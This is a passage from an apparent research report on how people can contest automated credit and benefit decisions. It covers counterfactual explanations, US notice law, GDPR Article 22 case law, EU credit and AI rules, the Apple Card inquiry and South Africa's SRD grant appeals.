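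The model was a deliberately overfitted decision tree. It was right in only 68% of test cases, while a lender who accepted every applicant would have been right in 70%. A carefully built credit model would probably produce fewer absurd results, but the logical gap would remain.

In one of their counterexamples, a bank refuses loans when the predicted risk is above 0.5, and true risk falls steadily as savings rise. An applicant has a true risk of 0.80 and the model predicts 0.60, so the refusal is warranted. Someone with slightly more savings has a true risk of 0.74, but the model predicts 0.48 and the bank lends to him. A counterfactual explanation would show the applicant that a nearly identical person gets a loan. She would have found a real mistake in the bank's decision to lend to him, but her own refusal would still be correct.

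LIME may prove even less. If the model puts somebody's risk at 0.20 when it is really 0.40, the estimate is badly wrong, but the decision is the same because both figures are below the 0.5 threshold. With Anchors, an applicant may learn that her long repayment period almost guarantees a refusal, although lenders regard good savings as enough to justify a loan. The model must then be wrong about some people who have both, but she may not have good savings herself. If she does, she has a strong case, provided the rule about savings is right.

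Almost every model makes mistakes, so finding one in a case similar to an applicant's is weak evidence that the decision about her is wrong. It may still be a good reason to look further.

### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote study only counterfactual explanations and are somewhat more positive about them, largely because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German borrower whose chances improved when he asked for more money would probably be entitled to a review. The two papers are therefore compatible, and an organisation could use both standards at different stages of an appeal.

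Counterfactuals are most useful in cases of discrimination. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. If a better test score would have got him an interview, that fact would support his case, but he would also need to show that his illness had affected his score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs could help him show this. An applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white may need no further evidence to demand a review.

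An applicant can claim that race affected the decision even if the fairness report shows no difference between groups. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly across groups and still treat one member of a group worse because of who they are. The reviewer would still have to ask why race made a difference, since a lender may use race to bring groups' error rates closer together.

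Finding the counterfactual that reveals discrimination is difficult. A job applicant might have succeeded either with another year of experience or if he had been white, and an employer that chooses which explanation to give can mention only the experience. Testing each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination, because an employer might reject a woman it would have accepted only if she were both white and male. With 10 sensitive characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value.

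Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose several counterfactuals themselves, with advice from a case worker who knows the system and the law. This is close to what-if access. The organisation would have to limit the number of queries, because unlimited queries could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information. For errors in the data, they recommend the simpler step of having applicants check their records. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, the applicant is more likely to find the mistake this way than by asking for counterfactuals.

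The two papers also differ about how far an applicant can rely on the organisation to help. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want creditworthy people to get loans, but admit that many real disputes are more adversarial. Huang and Grote assume a conflict of interest, because a company that reveals its errors may lose public trust or face legal claims. Huang and Grote's assumption seems safer when deciding who should control the evidence, because a bank may want to lend to creditworthy people and still prefer not to help them prove that its model is faulty.

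### When the rule itself is wrong

A borrower may accept everything in her file and the risk estimate based on it, but think the threshold is too strict. Under the definitions above, the bank's refusal is warranted because it followed its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise such ethical objections but leave them to existing research on fairness.

People need to know the reasons for a rule to argue that it is wrong. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) calls openness about these reasons "transparency of rationale" and distinguishes it from transparency about the system. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified.

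The lender in the specimen disclosure based its threshold of 23.1% on an estimate that a wrongful refusal costs the applicant €1,000 in extra interest. Suppose it refuses a borrower whose risk is 25%. If she can show that such people actually pay an extra €1,400, the lender's own formula gives a different threshold:

(€500 + €1,400) / (€500 + €1,400 + €5,000) = 27.5%

The lender should have accepted the applicant under its own published reasoning. Her challenge extends the approach of Freiesleben and colleagues from the facts of a case to the rule, because she is still holding the lender to its own principles. Without the disclosure, she could only have said that the threshold seemed too strict.

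The principles themselves are harder to challenge. She might argue that extra interest is too narrow a measure of harm, since some refused applicants lose their jobs because they cannot repair their cars. The lender could accept the facts and still disagree about their importance. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies the political idea of public reason to such disputes. It proposes that the organisation should justify its system by principles that citizens share, not by controversial claims that some could reasonably reject. That would rule out some justifications, but people who share a concern for refused borrowers could still disagree about whether to value the harm at €1,000 or €2,000.

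Published results can also support a challenge to the rule without proving that a particular refusal was wrong. The example lender wrongly refused applicants under 25 more often than its own fairness requirement allowed. A refused 23-year-old could use this to argue that the lender should change its system, but the figures would not show whether it had wrongly refused her.

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes making individual decisions easier to check against stated rules by giving every contestable system a "compliance contract". Lawyers and developers would list the relevant laws and policies, turn them into measurable requirements and write these in a formal language. They would then discuss the result with the people involved, preferably including the regulator. When somebody contested a decision, a program would check it against the requirements.

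One example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing system raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated and cleared the airline. A compliance contract could have required Lufthansa to sell all its cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones, and to keep each price tier within 30% of its average over the previous five years. Checking a fare later would require records of when each tier sold out, what prices the airline had set and which version of the system it was using.

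Whoever writes such requirements decides in advance which complaints can succeed. A 10% margin would give passengers a much stronger case than a 30% margin, so the organisation should publish its reasons for the figure. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on outside events. Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate, an interactive tool from 2021, uses norms to generate arguments for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues support the idea but consider the tool difficult to use in practice, because someone must specify all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. A program can easily check that a lender accepted everyone with a risk below 23.1%, but it would be hard for it to check whether staff had "good reason" to overrule a score.

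A successful challenge to a rule affects more than one person. If the threshold should be 27.5%, the lender has also misapplied its principles to everyone it refused with a risk between 23.1% and 27.5%. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* recommends different remedies for public bodies, depending on whether the error is in one case or in the rule. For an error in one case, a court can cancel the decision and order the agency to reconsider it. For an unlawful threshold or criterion, the court can declare it unlawful, order a redesign and stop the agency from using the system in the meantime. A reviewer who can change only individual decisions needs a way to refer problems with a rule to someone who can change it.

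Organisations should therefore say which kinds of challenge they accept. The Australian government's draft ethics principles of 2019 would have let people challenge "the use or output of the algorithm", which covers both. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 responses to the draft. Respondents broadly agreed that contestability should protect individuals but disagreed about what it was, and some asked decision makers to settle what people could contest.

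### Exceptions and consistent treatment

Every successful appeal raises the question of how to treat other people in the same position. Loi and colleagues imagine someone who accepts that a system is justified overall but asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" They reply that making an exception would be inconsistent. In their example, a hospital allocates a scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, until the head physician's son needs it and the person in charge gives it to him. This fails to treat the other patients with equal respect. If the hospital made an exception for everyone who wanted one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose.

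A justified lending rule will still refuse some people who would have repaid, because the information needed to avoid such mistakes may not exist, or may be too expensive or intrusive to collect.

The objection is weak against appeals based on incorrect data, because removing someone else's debt from an applicant's file means applying the same rule to the right facts. It also doesn't apply to a challenge that changes the rule for everyone. It is strongest against appeals based on relevant facts that the system left out, because the man with the new job contract wants the bank to consider something it did not consider for other applicants.

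But an exception open to everyone with the same evidence is itself a rule. The bank could announce that it will reconsider any refused applicant who has a signed contract for a permanent job. The physician's son had an influential father but no such evidence. Exceptions for people with good evidence can also help the bank lend to people who are likely to repay, unlike exceptions for everyone who wants one. Treating like cases alike may even require such exceptions, since two applicants with identical files are not alike if only one is about to start a better job.

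*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes a more demanding ideal, individualised justice, in which each person deserves to be assessed as a unique individual. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve this ideal, because it means assessing a case on its merits without generalising from earlier ones. A reviewer who works through a list of acceptable documents is still generalising, and so falls short of the ideal.

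The strict form of the ideal does not suit lending very well, because nobody can predict whether a person will repay without comparing her, at least implicitly, with other borrowers. The ideal makes more sense when the question is about something that has already happened, such as whether a benefit claimant hid part of her income. A reviewer can often answer that from her bank statements and her own account, regardless of how many people like her have committed fraud.

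Even in lending, no list can cover every relevant fact, so a reviewer has to judge unfamiliar evidence on its merits. To stay consistent, the bank can record the reviewer's reason and accept the same kind of evidence from later applicants. It could also reopen earlier refusals where it already has such evidence on file.

Binns warns that, in practice, organisations may apply human judgment inconsistently and so create new inequalities. An exception that is formally open to everyone may mainly help people who know about it and can easily get the documents. The bank could reduce this problem by asking every applicant just above the threshold for the same additional evidence before refusing them. This would cost more than waiting for appeals, but the man with the new contract would no longer need to know that he could appeal.

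## Reasons and review for people refused credit

Few lenders ask for more evidence before they refuse a loan, so the applicant usually has to find out what counted against her and challenge it herself. American law entitles her to reasons and to an accurate credit file, but it does not require the lender to reconsider. European law increasingly lets her demand a review as well.

### Why lenders owe applicants reasons

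In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) takes up her question and argues that people have a moral right to an explanation when powerful institutions make important decisions about them.

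The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence an institution's rules, plan their lives to meet them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes. A loan applicant might argue for a higher threshold, pay off a debt before applying, or prove that a debt in her file belongs to someone else. She can do little of this if she has to guess the rules.

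Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Lenders can qualify even though nobody is forced to borrow, because many people cannot carry out reasonable plans without credit.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, to answer the objection that applicants only need evidence of unfair treatment, which audits can provide at less cost. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most people in his position have no lawyer in the family and would not see what the score implied. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs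 to know the employer's reason before she can dispute it.

Cost is a harder problem, because detailed personal explanations for everyone would be expensive and short general ones might be useless. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in broad terms, give the main reasons for them, and provide experts who help people use the information for free, much as caseworkers help benefit claimants. Institutions should also explain what generally leads to good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. They would not have to reconstruct how the system reached each decision.

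A broad description of a very complex model may be inaccurate, and people may think they understand a decision when they don't. Vredenburgh accepts that some explanations will be rough. But if a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out systems whose rules they have no chance to learn.

Vredenburgh's proposal works better for challenging a rule than for finding a mistake in a file. The invented bank could truthfully announce that it refuses people with large debts relative to their income, and the woman whose file includes a stranger's debt would assume that this did not apply to her. Vredenburgh does allow for more personal explanations where credit matters more to people's lives, such as in a society with very unequal incomes. She thinks these explanations matter less where lenders use many different scoring models, presumably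 because someone who fails one may pass another.

Vredenburgh also warns that people can't use an explanation to get a decision overturned unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process achieves little if people don't know whether they have grounds to appeal. American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals but provides no general appeals process.

### What an American refusal notice says

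Suppose the woman with the risk score of 0.23 had applied to an American bank for $10,000. Two federal laws would determine what the bank had to tell her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must announce its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires further information if the lender relied on a credit report. Lenders usually put everything in one letter, called an adverse-action notice. Hers might say:

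> We cannot approve your application for a $10,000 loan. Our main reasons are that your financial obligations are too high for your income and that your credit history is too short. We used a report from the credit agency named below. The agency did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You may request a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information. Your credit score was 655, on a scale from 300 to 850.

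The notice must also give the agency's contact details, the main factors that lowered her credit score, and the name of the federal body that enforces the ban on discrimination.

The lender must give the specific reasons that led to the refusal. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not score enough points. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in guidance from 2022 and 2023 that this also applies to lenders whose models are too complex for them to understand. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The guidance interpreted a duty already in the regulation, so the duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

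However, the lender does not have to justify its reasons. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, it may write "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted against the applicant. If it refuses a car loan because of the car's age, it must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repayment. The applicant learns which factor mattered but does not get the normative explanation that Vredenburgh thinks she needs.

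A lender also has some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose them by any of several methods. It can, for instance, list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, more points are better and the pass mark is 200.

| Factor | The woman | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
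|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Late payments | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Income | 70 | 62 | 65 |
| **Total** | **185** | **202** | **235** |

She was furthest behind people who just passed on debt, by 15 points, and furthest behind all applicants on credit history, by 25 points, so a lender that gave only its top reason could mention either one. If removing the stranger's debt would raise her debt points from 30 to 48, her total would be 203 and she would pass. The comparison with all applicants would have directed her to her credit history, which is accurate and which she can do little about except wait. Most notices give more than one reason, and the commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help, so she would probably see both. But neither method tests which mistake, if corrected, would have changed the result.

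The bank also does not have to include in the notice its threshold, how far she missed it by, or how often it refuses people who would have repaid. The score of 655 comes from the credit agency. The bank can generally withhold its own risk score if its model also uses information from outside the credit report, such as income.

### Correcting a file is not an appeal

The woman can request her credit report, find the debt, and dispute it with the credit agency. The agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. It must also pass her dispute to the company that reported the debt, which must investigate too. If they still disagree with her, she can add a short statement to her file.

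Errors in credit reports are common enough to matter. In a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 consumers check their reports from the three large national agencies. About one in five found a mistake that an agency corrected. For about one in 20 of all participants, the correction raised their credit score enough to move them into a better risk category.

If the agency deletes the debt, she can ask it to notify any lender that received her report in the previous six months. But the bank has no duty to reopen her application. She can apply again, but that may mean another credit check, and the loan may cost more by then. If she needed the money to repair her car, correcting her file a month later may not help her in time.

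Correcting a credit file also addresses only one of the grounds for overturning a refusal. The man who is about to start a permanent job has an accurate file, so he has nothing to dispute. The credit agency cannot change the bank's threshold or tell a borrower whether equally good models would have accepted her. Some lenders have staff who reconsider refusals on request, but federal credit law does not require them to.

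### What American regulators and states have changed

Federal policy has moved away from policing unequal outcomes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. That November the CFPB proposed removing liability for such effects from Regulation B. The proposal weakened the legal pressure on lenders to do what the monitor did at Upstart and look for less discriminatory models, but it did not affect the duty to give refused applicants reasons.

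These changes make individual notices more important, although one applicant's letter cannot reveal a pattern across groups.

States may also find it harder to strengthen the rules on credit reports. In October 2025 the CFPB reversed its 2022 position and issued an interpretation saying that federal law overrides many state laws on the subject.

Colorado went furthest towards a right to appeal. Its 2024 AI act covered lending and other important decisions. After an unfavourable decision, an organisation would have had to state its main reasons, explain how the AI system had contributed, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it. The act's value to bank customers was doubtful from the beginning, because a bank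 would count as complying if its regulator examined it under AI guidance at least as strict as the act.

California has taken another approach, with privacy rules on automated decisions that start to apply on 1 January 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). People will be able to opt out of automation for some important decisions, including lending, unless the business lets them appeal to a human. But the state's privacy law exempts most of the personal data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy rules. An American who is refused credit by a bank in 2026 therefore cannot count on either state's law for an appeal.

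### Access and review under European data protection law

In the European Union, the woman could begin with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data that the bank and the credit agency hold about her, so she could find the stranger's debt. Under Article 16 she could insist that they correct the error.

Article 22 gives her further rights if the refusal was a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo explains that EU data protection authorities read the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. They also say that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a bank cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve every score.

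An organisation may automate a decision despite the prohibition if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The man with the new job contract could use the right to give his point of view to raise facts that the application form left out. But Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer has to examine, how quickly, or when the bank must change its decision.

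Authorities have started to impose large penalties for breaches. Rijo links Uber's fine of €825 million to automated decisions under Article 22.

#### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

Article 22 was difficult to apply when lenders bought scores from an agency. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete an entry that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores. It refused to say which information it had used or how much weight it gave each item, because it considered this a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court.

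SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. If so, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its scoring, and the lender could not have explained a method it had never seen, so applicants would have had nobody to ask. To close this gap, the Court of Justice counted the score itself as an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it. The prohibition on such decisions therefore applies to credit agencies too, and they need one of the exceptions. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided one.

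The ruling does not make it easy to get a refusal reversed. A reviewer at SCHUFA can correct the score, but only the lender can grant the loan. If the "decision" was SCHUFA's, the lender may tell the applicant to complain to SCHUFA instead. A lender could also tell its staff to rely less on the score. If staff actually did so, applicants would gain from the human judgment, but Article 22 might no longer apply to either organisation.

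#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and what an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that CK could not afford it. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the meaningful information about the logic of its assessment that Article 15 requires. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna authorities refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already disclosed enough. Oddly, the information it had disclosed suggested that CK's credit was particularly good.

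In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained that a company must describe, clearly and concisely, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people would not understand either. The explanation has to help people use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision, and information as confusing as what CK received would hardly do that.

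The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider weak grounds for overturning a decision. It would still help the woman with the stranger's debt. If she learned that she would have got the loan with €5,000 less debt, but had never borrowed that much, she would have good reason to check her file.

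Vredenburgh would also want companies to give the reasons for the rule. The judgment requires them to disclose the principles they applied, but in context this means how they used the data. A credit agency could probably comply without explaining why it thinks frequent changes of address should lower a score, and the lender that buys the score would not have to say how it weighed a wrongful refusal against a default.

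Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company cannot refuse an answer just by claiming a trade secret, and that national law cannot exclude access in all such cases. The company must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This prevents the company from judging its own claim, but an applicant who wants €10,000 for a car repair is unlikely to wait for a court. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court followed the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

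### A right to a review from the lender

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive deals more directly with who has to reconsider a loan decision. It is due to apply from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of a borrower's ability to repay involves automated processing of personal data, she has the right to ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She also has the right to give the lender her point of view and to request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

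"Involves" covers many more cases than "solely" does in Article 22. A bank could not escape the duty by showing that a loan officer had considered the score and made the final decision. It also could not send the applicant to the credit agency, because the bank must do the review itself. When it refuses a loan, it must tell her if the assessment was automated and explain how she can obtain a human assessment and contest the decision. The woman with the stranger's debt would be in a much stronger position than under American law, because correcting her file and reconsidering her loan could be one process.

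Even so, the bank reviews its own decision, and the directive does not specify how strong the applicant's evidence must be. A reviewer could confirm that the score was above the threshold and close the case. The details depend on national law, since each country implements the directive itself. Countries could help applicants more by setting deadlines and requiring reviewers to give reasons when they uphold a refusal.

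Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation but not to a review. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system and the person affected considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 December 2027 as the delayed start date for the rules on high-risk systems, and the right will probably have little effect before then. Even then, borrowers may not gain much from it, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

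| Law | Credit decisions covered | Explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit laws | All refusals | Specific main reasons | None, but applicants can dispute errors in the credit file |
| GDPR | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | By a human, if the lender relies on a contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Most consumer loans, if the assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, and the logic and risks of the processing | By the lender, of the assessment and the decision |
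| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |

None of these laws requires the lender to publish its threshold or the value it places on a wrongful refusal. An applicant may therefore get a review without knowing what standard the reviewer should apply.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make it easier to use them.

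The proposal also addresses an old dispute about the exception for contracts. The Commission wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A strict reader would say that a bank that automates its refusals because this is cheaper and faster fails this test, since an employee could have made the decisions.

The member states have mostly resisted the first change and accepted the second. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early text from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, because it appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The next draft kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But it included the Commission's reading of "necessary"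 in a recital, a passage that guides how courts interpret the law. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but nothing has become law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no changes to the rules on automated decisions among the position's main changes to the GDPR, so the spring drafts are still the clearest guide to what governments want. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and the package has attracted more than 1,000 amendments there (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament should agree its position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger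 Datenschutz*). In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft.

If the Council's drafts became law, a refused borrower could no longer argue that the bank should not have automated her refusal. She would keep the right to human intervention, because it applies whenever a lender relies on the exception for contracts. This seems a reasonable exchange for most applicants, provided the review is real, because an employee who makes the first decision by following the score does little for them.

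The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a 2025 act has allowed organisations to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records.

### Apple Card

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which approved applicants and set their credit limits. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. According to Hansson, customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. His wife's limit went up after his posts attracted attention. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, said his limit was ten times his wife's.

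The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its report in March 2021. It analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records generally had similar results. Goldman could also explain the decisions people had complained about by factors such as income, credit scores, existing debts and missed payments.

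Many of the complaints came from couples who shared their money and expected the same limit, but the bank assessed each spouse separately. A woman who had mostly used a card on her husband's account could have a much thinner credit record than his, even if they paid the bills together.

The department was more critical of how Apple and Goldman had treated their customers. It found that poor customer service and a lack of transparency had damaged trust in the decisions. Customers unhappy with their limit had to wait six months before asking Goldman to reconsider it. The bank dropped this policy after the complaints.

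American notice rules may not have given Hansson's wife a right to a statement of reasons, even though her credit limit was a twentieth of her husband's. She had received a card, so the bank had not refused her. Under Regulation B, a low limit counts as an adverse action if the applicant asked for a larger amount, but people who apply for a credit card often don't name one.

#### What each practice would have caught

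A fairness report published at the launch could have answered the accusation of sex discrimination more than a year before the regulator did. It would have reassured readers only if they accepted comparing people with similar credit records. Suppose a bank gives everyone with a short record a limit of $4,000 and everyone with a long one $12,000. If 60% of women and 40% of men have short records, women's average limit is $7,200 and men's is $8,800. The difference disappears when the bank compares only people with similar records. That is good evidence that the bank treats men and women with the same record alike, but it does not show whether record length should count for so much.

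The regulator partly recognised this limit. It cleared the bank but argued that credit scoring and the laws against discrimination in lending both needed modernising to improve access to credit.

Value transparency would have addressed the couples' misunderstanding. Goldman could have stated that it assessed individuals, not households, and explained why. There are good reasons for this policy. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders often refused to give married women credit in their own names, and spouses can divorce or run up debts separately. But the policy also favours whichever spouse has held the accounts, which in many couples is the husband. If Goldman had published the policy and this drawback, critics could have debated the policy instead of suspecting that the algorithm used sex. Customers would also have known that being an additional user on someone else's account might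 do little for their own credit record.

Hansson's wife could not have learned from either document why her limit was so low. She needed an explanation of her result and a reviewer who could look at her file, correct any errors, and consider the income and savings she shared with her husband. A reviewer who saw many such cases might also have noticed that the policy on spouses was causing them, and told the people who could change it. But appeals from dissatisfied customers would have been a poor way to find out whether the bank discriminated against women in general, because the most visible complaints suggested discrimination that did not appear in the data on all applicants.

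Goldman showed that it could reconsider a limit quickly when it raised hers. Her husband had a large Twitter audience, while customers without one still had to wait six months.

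## How appeals work and fail in public benefits

Benefits agencies usually have to offer an appeal, unlike most American lenders. Whether an appeal can correct a mistake depends on its rules, such as what evidence the reviewer may consider.

### The stages of an appeal

In a hypothetical case, an agency stops a man's benefit of €600 a month because a database lists him as an employee. He left that job a year ago, but his employer never reported it. His appeal has nine stages and can fail at any of them.

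| Stage | What matters for the claimant |
|---|---|
| Notice | Whether the letter names the database and the employer, so that he knows what to dispute |
| Filing | How long he has to appeal, and whether he can do it on paper or in person |
| Payment meanwhile | Whether the agency keeps paying him until the reviewer decides |
| Burden of proof | Whether he must prove that he has no job, or the agency must prove that he has one |
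| What the reviewer may see | Whether a letter from his old employer counts, or only the data the agency used |
| What the reviewer may change | Whether the reviewer can restore the benefit or only ask the agency to look again |
| Deadline | How soon the reviewer must decide |
| Remedy | Whether he gets the missed payments, and whether someone corrects the database |
| Feedback | Whether the people who run the system learn that the database is out of date |

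In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits, because people may have nothing to live on while they wait. If the man's appeal takes four months and the agency keeps paying, he receives €2,400 that he may have to repay if he loses. If the agency stops paying and he wins, he gets the money late, perhaps after losing his flat. Deciding whether claimants or public funds carry the risk of a slow appeal is a value choice, like setting the threshold for a loan. Continued payment doesn't help new applicants, who have no existing benefit.

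The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose an agency says a claimant has a job, but the employer has closed and nobody has the records. The claimant wins if the agency must prove that he has a job and loses if he must prove that he doesn't. An agency can shift this burden to claimants without any change in the law by treating a database match as proof and waiting for them to respond.

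### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). Since April 2022, the rules have required people to apply online.

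Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes two automatic checks. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) searches government tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population databases for each applicant. It also asks banks how much money reached the applicant's account that month, and refuses anyone who received more than R624. If the two checks give different results, the bank check prevails.

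Both checks make predictable mistakes. The databases still list people who should have been removed long ago. The bank check doesn't account for the reason for a deposit, so it counts loans and money held for a relative as income. A woman with no earnings would be over the limit if her sister sent her R700 towards a funeral.

The number of eligible people the checks exclude is uncertain. The organisations that challenged the rules cited a 2021 estimate that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%. That estimate is rough and predates the 2022 rules. When those rules took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month, but the government had also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the fall does not measure wrongful rejections. A court settlement later raised the threshold to R624.

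#### An appeal without new evidence

Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal, again only online, to a tribunal that the minister appointed. They could not submit evidence they had not given SASSA when they applied, and the application form had no place for additional information. The woman with the R700 deposit therefore could not show the tribunal her sister's message explaining the money. The rule blocked the two most straightforward grounds for overturning a decision, that the data was incorrect or that the system left out relevant facts.

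In August 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's challenge to Twala's judgment. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the social development department's lawyer said applicants can correct mistakes after SASSA tells them why it refused them. They update their details in the relevant database, and the tribunal checks it again. This could help a former student still listed in the student aid database, if someone corrects the entry in time. It would not help the woman, because her bank's record is accurate. Twala also thought it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for keeping government databases up to date.

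The lawyer for the organisations told the court that SASSA's applicants file about one million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". Most of the refusals may be correct, but the failure rate is weak evidence of this, because an appeal that repeats the original check on the same data will normally give the same answer.

#### The government's case and the judgment

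The National Treasury argued that a programme this large needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method could verify income as reliably as the bank check. It expected a broader appeal process to correct wrongful refusals. Before the High Court ruled, the state conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence and a full rehearing.

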